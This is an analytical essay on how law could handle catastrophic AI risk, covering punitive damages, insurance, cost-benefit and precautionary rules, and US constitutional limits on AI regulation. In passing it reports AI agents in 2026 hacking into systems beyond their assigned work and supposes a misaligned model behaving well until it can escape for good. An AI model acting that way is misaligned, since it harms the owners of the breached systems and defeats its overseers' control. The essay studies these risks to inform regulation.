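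The Court gives some weight to potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits this to potential harm to the plaintiff, and bars juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the case. At $10 million per life, one plaintiff's share of a one-in-a-million extinction risk is worth $10, so the formula would give her an extra $20. Current doctrine therefore probably rules out an award of the size Weil needs. A jury can still consider the danger to others when it decides how blameworthy the defendant was, but the limits on the size of the award remain.

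Current law also allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that followed the industry's best practices and still took a one-in-a-million risk would probably not meet that standard. A legislature could remove this requirement by statute, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

Even if the award were lawful, collecting it could be difficult. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which wouldn't cover $160 billion. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees and bring the total above $160 billion. But the company also has $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so its suppliers would have claims on the same money. Once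 an award is big enough to bankrupt a developer, making it bigger adds no deterrence, so a $16 trillion award would give a company much the same incentive as a $160 billion one.

Spreading the charge over several incidents would help. If a developer expected 20 compensable incidents instead of a 50% chance of one, the charge for each would be only $4 billion. This is more realistic now than when Weil proposed it, since OpenAI alone had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026. But many of them didn't harm anyone enough to justify a lawsuit, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment. A victim who accepts $1 million in a private settlement has no reason to insist that the developer pay for a risk to everyone else.

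The proposal fails if no warning comes. A system that could recognise its best opportunity might behave well until it could escape for good. Its developer would never pay damages, while a competitor with a clumsier and perhaps less dangerous model would pay them repeatedly. The July agents were not this discreet, but a later system could be. Weil's approach therefore protects best against misalignment that shows itself early, which ordinary testing and incident reporting are also most likely to catch.

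### Compulsory insurance and what insurers will cover

A legislature could try to solve the insolvency problem by requiring developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. Victims would then have a better chance of collecting, and developers would pay for the risk before any accident. Insurers can also demand safety measures and charge careless customers more. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this with fire insurance. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so an owner who considers only his own house will spend too little on it. An insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to encourage him to spend more. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI companies would have a reason to pay for safety research that benefited them all.

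Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. In other industries, insurers deal with this by inspecting customers and requiring deductibles. Inspecting a frontier model is much harder than checking a sprinkler system, though, and the best evaluators currently depend on developers for access. Insurers also have few past AI losses to work from. A house fire usually leads to only a few claims, but a single flaw in a model that many businesses use could produce thousands at once.

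Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general business liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS fears this will hold back businesses that can't operate without insurance. An exclusion is weak evidence that the risk is high, because an insurer may also refuse a risk it can't price.

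Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but these may not cover misalignment. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Both kinds could exclude damage caused by an agent that hacks into a bank when it is supposed to be doing research. The amounts insured are also small. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites disputed reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, about 0.2% of Weil's example award.

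Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company added that it might be unable to get cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and that its existing insurance may not be enough for harm caused by its models' own behaviour. Anthropic hedges these warnings and gives no probability or dollar limit, but it concedes Weil's main point that some of the harm it could cause is too large for anyone to pay for.

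Compulsory insurance becomes a ban if nobody will sell the required policy, so a legislature that demanded $1 trillion of cover would in effect halt frontier development. As Weil understood it in 2024, policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Requiring that much cover would protect the victims of a serious cyberattack, but it would do nothing about extinction. An insurer never has to pay a claim after everyone is dead, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk, however high it is.

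Combining compulsory insurance with Weil's punitive damages would in theory fix this, because the insurer would have to pay for the extinction risk whenever a smaller incident led to an award. But California and some other states don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, on the ground that the wrongdoer should feel the punishment. A legislature that wanted both would have to change that rule, and the constitutional limits on the award would still apply.

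Nuclear power offers a more modest model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a large accident. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act limits the operators' liability to about that amount. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each company a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one company's disaster. Congress could create it without waiting for insurers to estimate the probability of extinction. The contributions would have to be high enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A liability cap like the nuclear industry's would again leave the largest harms out of developers' costs. The United States has never relied on insurance alone to prevent a meltdown, and nuclear operators also need a federal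 licence and must accept federal inspections.

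## How much risk justifies precaution

Licences and inspections cost money even if no accident would have happened without them. A legislature considering them for AI developers has to decide how large a risk justifies the expense, and it has no reliable estimate of the risk. It could use any of three rules. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. The precautionary principle lets a legislature act before the scientific evidence is conclusive, and some versions require it to. Under maximin, the legislature chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities.

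### The cost-benefit threshold

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth its cost when:

*p > C ÷ (r × L)*

C includes everything society gives up, such as delayed medicines, as well as the companies' own expenses.

If a halt to frontier development cost $500 billion and removed 10% of the risk (both figures are invented), it would be worth its cost when the chance of extinction exceeds 1 in 16,000. This values the deaths of eight billion people at $80 quadrillion, using the $10 million per life that illustrated Weil's damages formula above. But a $1 billion catastrophe, roughly the smallest property loss that California's SB 53 counts, could never justify the halt, which would save only $100 million on average even if that disaster were certain. The table compares the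 halt with a disclosure rule that costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk (also invented figures).

| Loss | Probability that justifies the halt | Probability that justifies the disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None |
| $1 trillion | None | 1 in 100 |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $80 quadrillion (extinction) | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 8 million |

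The result depends on the choice of L. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. Even if that were 100 times too high, the true figure would be 1 in 2,000, still well above the threshold for extinction. Someone who thinks AI could at worst kill a million people would need the chance of that outcome to be 50% to support the same halt. People who disagree about the worst case could therefore disagree about the halt even if they agree about everything that AI agents did in 2026.

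The dollar value assigned to extinction is open to dispute. The $10 million per life reflects what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, and the resulting total of $80 quadrillion is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. At $1 million per life, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,600. At $10 million per life, also counting future generations, with 100 times as many people as are alive now, lowers it to 1 in 1.6 million. A legislature's choice among these values could therefore change the threshold a thousandfold, even with no new evidence about AI.

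The cost of a halt is also uncertain. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's halt delayed treatments that would have saved 1% of them, another 600,000 people would die, adding $6 trillion to the cost. The extinction risk needed to justify the halt would then rise to about 1 in 1,200.

Nobody has measured r. It could be negative, because if American developers stop, some of their staff and customers may move to less careful companies abroad. If the halt is equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or raise it by 5%, the average reduction is 2.5% and the threshold rises to 1 in 4,000. If it is equally likely to cut or raise the risk by 10%, the average is zero and no probability of extinction can justify the halt. If the average is negative, a higher chance of extinction makes the halt a worse idea. A high estimate of p therefore can't justify a halt without some evidence about r.

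Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers may fear that regulation would put their country at an economic or military disadvantage. They reply that most cutting-edge research happens in the United States and China, that China and the EU have regulated AI more actively than the United States has, and that a domestic law can encourage international cooperation by showing commitment. These are fairly good arguments for testing or licensing, since a developer can comply without moving, but they are weaker for a halt, which gives developers a much stronger reason to leave.

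A regulator who can't estimate a probability may still be able to give a range. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends break-even analysis for such cases. If a technology costs society $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban is a bad idea no matter how likely each value in that range is. Similarly, someone who is confident that the chance of extinction is between 1% and 25% doesn't need a better estimate to conclude that it exceeds a threshold of 1 in 16,000, though someone whose range starts at one in a million does.

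Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years. He calls this "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. If those outcomes range from extinction to enormous benefits, break-even analysis gives no answer.

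### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle says that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is not by itself a reason to delay protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this to "cost-effective" measures against environmental damage. A government can still reject a measure that costs too much. The weak form easily supports incident reporting for AI developers.

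The strong form forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. Under this rule, frontier developers would have to stop training until they could show that the next model would not escape control. This would amount to a ban, like the order the eight states want against OpenAI.

The main objection to the strong form is that precautions create risks of their own. A ban on new models might leave a disease uncured or deprive security teams of tools for finding software flaws, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't. The strong form would therefore forbid the ban as well as the models. Sunstein similarly argues that strict rules on genetically modified crops could deny cheap food to very poor people, and that eliminating the worst climate scenarios at any cost would probably increase unemployment and poverty.

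He also notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, once standard examples of technologies requiring extreme caution, now look "badly out of date" as examples. This is a fair warning to people who are sure that AI is different, but governments have also been too lax about real dangers, as they were with asbestos.

Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. Arbel and colleagues quote his suggestion that an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" could replace the precautionary principle in special cases where nobody can assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic risks. Whether AI is such a case depends on how much weight expert estimates deserve.

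### Maximin

Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B because its worst outcome is less bad. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably choose A, but if you don't know the odds, B seems sensible.

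The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when three conditions all held: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and any probabilities assigned to it are at least doubtful. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

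Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, concludes that the rule generally makes people worse off, but that it is attractive in four situations:

- The worst cases are very bad and fairly likely.
- They are very unlikely, but bad enough to dominate the expected costs.
- Nobody can assign probabilities.
- Very bad outcomes are more probable than usual, because the distribution has a "fat tail".

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. In the other two, Sunstein warns against giving up large gains, including "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes of low or unknown probability. In his 2024 article, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what people would lose by avoiding it. For example, maximin would require banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net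 benefits but might instead lose $10 million. That would be silly, since $10 million is a small loss for a country.

Arbel and colleagues think AI is the kind of technology that calls for maximin. They suggest requiring a licence before a company develops a new system, rather than banning AI research. They compare AI to nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, which are useful, but governments limit who can pursue them. They also point out that AI's benefits are as uncertain as its risks, so it is inconsistent to dismiss only the risks as speculative.

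They give four replies to the objection that maximin would sacrifice too much. First, many of AI's benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation need not prevent all use. Second, avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will keep inventing things without very powerful AI. Third, a government could relax the rules if it needed AI to stop an asteroid or a pandemic. Fourth, they see an ethical duty to err on the side of caution, especially since future generations could still choose to speed up.

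The last reply is the best of the four, because extinction is permanent and the harm from a delay usually isn't, except for people who die waiting for a treatment. The asteroid reply works better as a defense of licensing than of a halt, since a country that had stopped development might not be able to build the system it needed in time. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a marginal gain in preparedness can't justify avoiding all regulation. This is true, but few of their opponents need to claim otherwise.

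This argument for maximin has two deeper problems. First, it is based on the claim that AI's future is too uncertain for probabilities, but it also relies on hundreds of experts who consider the risk of catastrophe substantial. Second, if the risk is substantial, cost-benefit analysis already supports a good deal of regulation without maximin.

Maximin also can't compare measures that only reduce a risk. Extinction is the worst case both with no regulation and under a licensing scheme that removes 10% of the danger, so maximin ranks the two equally. It might not favor even a worldwide halt, if advanced AI could have prevented extinction from another cause. A legislature that wants to take the worst case seriously would do better to use cost-benefit analysis with a large L.

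### Weitzman's theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that cost-benefit analysis can itself require extreme caution. Past data are a good guide to ordinary outcomes but contain little information about extreme ones. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, in which extreme events are very rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. An analyst has to allow for the possibility that it is wider than the data suggest. This gives the analyst's distribution a fat tail, which means that extreme events are assigned a higher probability.

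Weitzman then considered larger and larger disasters. In his model, the probability falls as the disaster grows, but the value of having a little more to consume afterwards rises much faster. The product of the two therefore grows without limit. He called this result the dismal theorem:

*E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞*

M is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one more unit in the future, and E[M | λ] is its expected value for a given λ. The parameter λ represents the value society places on its own survival, and in practice it limits how bad the worst outcome can be. Without that limit, the expected value of protection is infinite. Weitzman described this theorem as a very strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

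A finite λ removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on the number chosen, as it does with L. Weitzman calculates that if survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a value of 100, which is closer to ordinary estimates for a single human life, the same formula gives about 33%.

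Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, argued that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" about the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The probability of extreme outcomes must decline slowly enough (a sufficiently fat tail), and the value of extra consumption must rise steeply enough as people approach ruin. An analyst who rejects either assumption gets a finite answer. In a reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. His position seems reasonable, because a finite answer can still be very large.

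Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible catastrophes other than climate change. He considered climate change more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this might be little more than raw intuition. He could draw on 22 published studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using orbits and past collisions. Nobody has experienced the extreme outcomes of either climate change or AI, but estimates of AI risk rest on opinion rather than physical measurement.

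Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to drop extinction from an assessment of AI just because it is unlikely, but it doesn't identify a measure that would reduce the risk. He also asks how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power. The same question applies to halting AI development.

### What courts have required

A legislature can choose among these rules, within constitutional limits. An agency must follow its statute, and a court may decide how much risk the statute requires before the agency can act.

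In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a workplace rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. ELR's case summary *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) calls the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best", though sufficient for the old limit. OSHA justified the lower limit with a policy of assuming that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise.

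The lead opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA first had to show a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but that a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour as significant. OSHA had to show that benzene at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. In the petrol example, it would be enough to show that the chance of death was probably at least one in a thousand, even though death itself would remain unlikely.

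If a court applied the same test to an AI agency, the AI researchers' 5% estimate would be 50 times Stevens's higher figure. But a judge would probably want more than a survey. Stevens allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them, so an agency could rely on experiments and incident records without waiting for a disaster. The 2026 intrusions would probably support a finding that AI agents pose a significant risk of breaking into more computers. The agency would have a much harder time showing that the next model probably has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending human life.

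The decision also makes strong precaution harder to defend, because OSHA lost partly for requiring industry to prove that a safe level existed. An agency that presumed every new frontier model dangerous would face the same objection unless its statute clearly put the burden on developers. Congress could write such a statute, since the Court was interpreting the Occupational Safety and Health Act, not the Constitution.

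Stevens's odds suit extinction better than smaller catastrophes. If an AI disaster were certain to kill 51 Americans, enough to meet California's definition, the average American's chance of dying in it would be only about 1 in 7 million. A figure such as one in a billion is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Gasiola and colleagues point out that harm can be very unlikely in any single interaction with an AI system but quite likely over a year. If each task an agent performs has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, and companies run a billion tasks a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 63%.

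European law requires less proof. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, Pfizer challenged an EU ban on adding one of its antibiotics to animal feed. The EU feared that resistance to the drug would spread from animals to people. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary (UNEP 2002).

According to *Precautionary Principle*, a comment on the case, EU institutions can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or how serious it would be. But they must first assess the risk scientifically, and they can't rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council had gone further than its own scientific committee, which saw no immediate danger. The court allowed this because the Council gave its own scientific reasons.

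After the intrusions of 2026, misalignment is no longer purely hypothetical in this sense. The European Commission could probably defend a restriction on a released model if an evaluation found similar tendencies along with stronger hacking ability. A ban based on the risk of extinction would be harder to defend, because the last steps towards extinction are still theoretical. Under the *Pfizer* test, the Commission would have to explain that theory in a proper assessment, but it could act without waiting for proof.

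Such an assessment can reach very different results depending on its method. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who estimates probability from observed cases, may put the chance of something that has never happened at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and updates it, so would not arrive at zero. They warn that a company could choose the frequentist method and collect as little data as possible. They recommend making estimates under several methods, which would at least show a regulator how much the result depends on the method.

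### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion, a 1 in 8 billion chance of it justifies spending $1 million to remove a tenth of the risk. On this reasoning, anyone who can imagine a way for the world to end can demand money to prevent it. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens such an enormous harm that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing over your wallet. Weitzman raises a similar objection to his own principle, asking whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and says he doesn't know the full answer.

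One reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI development goes very badly and the survey's 5% are both probabilities that people act on when they buy insurance. This is a good reply for AI as a whole, but it is weaker for a single measure, because a state disclosure law might reduce the chance of extinction by only one in a million.

A regulator could instead ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff. Weitzman considers such cutoffs arbitrary, and companies could also exploit them. With a cutoff of two in a million, the regulator would ignore a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but 10,000 such runs would carry a combined risk of about 1%.

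Imaginary dangers can also cancel each other out. If halting AI development might prevent extinction in one far-fetched scenario and cause it in another, and there is no evidence for either, the decision should rest on the ordinary costs and benefits. This argument works against Pascal's mugger, but it works less well against concerns about misalignment, because there is evidence for some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

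Requiring evidence of a risk is better than setting a probability cutoff. Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic and the *Pfizer* court's rule against conjecture both support this. Weitzman thought each case had to be judged separately. He was less worried about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless mutations, which is reason to doubt that altered crops would overwhelm wild plants. By this standard, misalignment deserves a serious assessment and the threat from Pascal's mugger doesn't, though the standard can't be used to decide how much to spend.

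A society that spent 83% of its consumption on avoiding one catastrophe couldn't do the same for a second, so a legislature also has to compare measures by how much risk they remove per dollar. With the invented figures above, the disclosure rule removes 1% of the risk for $100 million, while the halt costs $50 billion for each 1%, or 500 times as much. The halt could still be worth its cost, but a legislature should adopt the disclosure rule first.

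## Constitutional and statutory limits on restricting AI development

Even if a legislature decides that a restriction on AI development is worthwhile, it may have to defend it in court. In the United States, the proof it needs depends largely on whether the measure restricts speech. Courts require hardly any evidence for a law that regulates only business conduct, but they usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that training or releasing a model is a form of speech. They can also challenge the authority of the body that acted, for example by arguing that an agency lacked authorization from Congress or that a state regulated activity outside its borders.

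### How the standard of proof rises

The level of scrutiny is how strong a justification a court requires to uphold a restriction. Rational-basis review, the lowest level, applies to most economic regulation. A law survives it if a legislator could plausibly have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislature's choice may be based on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The expert surveys and the intrusions of 2026 would more than meet this standard, probably even for a ban on training more capable models.

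Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech without targeting its message. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, which Congress feared would otherwise fail. The Court required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them directly and materially. It sent the case back for more evidence that the stations were in danger, and upheld the law five to four in 1997. A harm can be "real" under this test before it has happened, because legislators may rely on predictions that are supported by substantial evidence.

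Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. California had to identify an actual problem and show that the ban was necessary to solve it, and the Court said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The state's studies found a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, but did not prove causation. The Court had given weight to Congress's predictions in *Turner*, but it refused to give California's predictions the same weight.

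A halt to AI development could therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still fail in court. With the invented figures used above, a halt passed that test if the chance of extinction exceeded 1 in 16,000. Strict scrutiny has no formula that lets a large enough loss make up for weak proof. A survey with a median expert estimate of 5% looks a lot like ambiguous proof.

Courts are more flexible about national security. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court said the government didn't have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers at AI safety organisations, relies on this case to argue that speculative future harms can justify restricting AI models. It acknowledges that loss of control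 may be too abstract for some judges and considers AI-assisted biological weapons a closer match. The analogy to misalignment is also weaker because the groups in *Holder* had a record of killing people, and no misaligned model does.

No court appears to have applied these tests to a frontier safety law. The table gives the likely results, based on the evidence available at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Rational basis | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
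|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Passes | Probably passes, because the intrusions are real and earlier warnings could have helped | Uncertain; a confidential report might do the same job |
| Independent audits | Passes | Probably passes, because known safeguards have failed | Uncertain; better if limited to specific dangers |
| Licensing before release | Passes | Could pass for hacking ability; harder for loss of control | Probably fails without strong evidence of a specific danger |
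| Ban on training above a capability level | Probably passes | Probably fails, because the link between that level and a catastrophe is conjectural | Almost certainly fails |

### Whether a model is speech

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule because he wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for him. It held that his source code, the form of a program that people read and write, was expressive, and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs.

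Mark and Scher conclude from this case that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms and discuss them with one another, whereas nobody communicates ideas by exchanging trillions of numerical parameters. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and claim that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code.

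The distinction is sensible, but *Bernstein* gives it less support than has been claimed. The panel did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the rehearing never produced a decision. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a safer authority. In that case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it.

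A better precedent for treating model weights differently is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that generated instructions for when to buy and sell currency futures. The court held that these instructions were not protected speech because the company marketed them to be followed mechanically. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into a server sends commands that a machine can carry out without any person reading them.

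Text that people do read is harder to exclude from First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects what a person writes with a chatbot as that person's own speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a broader claim when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that the state was unconstitutionally forcing it to change the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. But Justice Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether those choices would still be expressive if the platform left them to an AI tool. In 2025, the judge in *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, said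 she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The speech argument is weakest against rules about misalignment. If a developer didn't intend its model to attack Hugging Face, requiring the developer to prevent such attacks doesn't suppress anything it wanted to say. But safety training can have side effects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code also made them more malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. A developer could argue that compulsory changes to a model's conduct would similarly change its opinions or tone. A court would probably want evidence that this had happened, and a rule would be easier to defend if it specified the result and let the company choose the training method.

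### Compelled disclosure and audits

Disclosure laws make companies say things they might prefer not to say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default. Commercial speech, such as advertising, usually gets a form of intermediate scrutiny named after *Central Hudson*. The most lenient standard, from *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, provided that the duty to disclose it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

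Even the lenient standard requires some evidence of harm. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said that a compelled disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". The intrusions of 2026 easily meet this test for a law about unauthorised hacking by AI agents. Whether the risk of extinction meets it is more debatable, but a state could justify most of the same reports by citing the risk of hacking.

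Another xAI case is the best guide to how judges will treat AI disclosures. It concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling of March 4, 2026. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. But he found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", since later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the state had demanded too much. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) shows that outside groups were still filing briefs in late July.

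California's SB 53 would be harder to defend than AB 2013. An incident report is mostly factual, but an assessment of catastrophic risk is a disputed judgement about the future. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law on children's online safety because it required businesses to "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. Those assessments went to the state attorney general, not the public, so a reporting requirement may be struck down even if the reports are confidential. The same court has blocked mandatory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

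SB 53's reports on internally used models are the furthest from ordinary commercial speech, because no customer is deciding whether to buy those models. They also matter most for misalignment, since the July breach began inside OpenAI. California can reasonably answer that SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety framework and describe its own reasoning, so the company doesn't have to endorse the state's view of AI. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a panel that blocked part of a social media law suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. They advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's position on a contested issue.

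Independent audits raise fewer speech problems. Requiring developers to let an auditor see documents and systems regulates business conduct, so rational-basis review should usually apply, but requiring them to publish the auditor's conclusions would count as compelled disclosure. If government inspectors carried out the audits, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would also matter. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An audit scheduled months ahead can easily give developers that chance.

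### Licences and training bans

Requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint if releasing the model is speech. Mark and Scher think courts could uphold such a requirement if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify a refusal. They add that these safeguards are unnecessary if the licence doesn't depend on content. That is slightly too generous to the government, because in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Supreme Court dropped some procedural requirements for content-neutral licences but still required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow a court to review their decisions.

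Clear standards for misalignment are difficult to write. An official could set a maximum score on a hacking test, but no comparable test exists for whether a model will obey its developer. A court could strike down a statute that let the official refuse any model that seemed unsafe, because it would give the official too much discretion. A rule based on whether an agent breaks out of a sealed computer would be easier to defend because it would concern the agent's actions. A rule based on whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon might trigger strict scrutiny because it would concern what the model says.

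Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium could bring courts closer to the rule in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. They read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This wording comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, not the Court's short unsigned one, though it has influenced later courts. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's decision.

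In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that there was not yet evidence of AI destruction comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. The 2026 intrusions did real damage, but they only slightly strengthen the evidence about AI.

The government's best reply is that training isn't speech. A training run communicates nothing to anyone, so a legislature could regulate it as an industrial process. The developer would answer that a government can also suppress speech by restricting the materials needed to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

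A limit on computing power is easier to defend as content-neutral than a limit on capabilities, because it applies whatever the model will say, while a capability limit that depends on tests of biological knowledge or persuasion looks more like a restriction on content. Under *Turner*, however, the government must also show that the computing limit would work despite improvements in training methods. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model, or releasing its weights, is speech. If a court held that no speech was involved, even a ban would probably survive.

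### What an agency can do without Congress

An agency can act only when a statute authorizes it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but the agency has to show that Congress did so.

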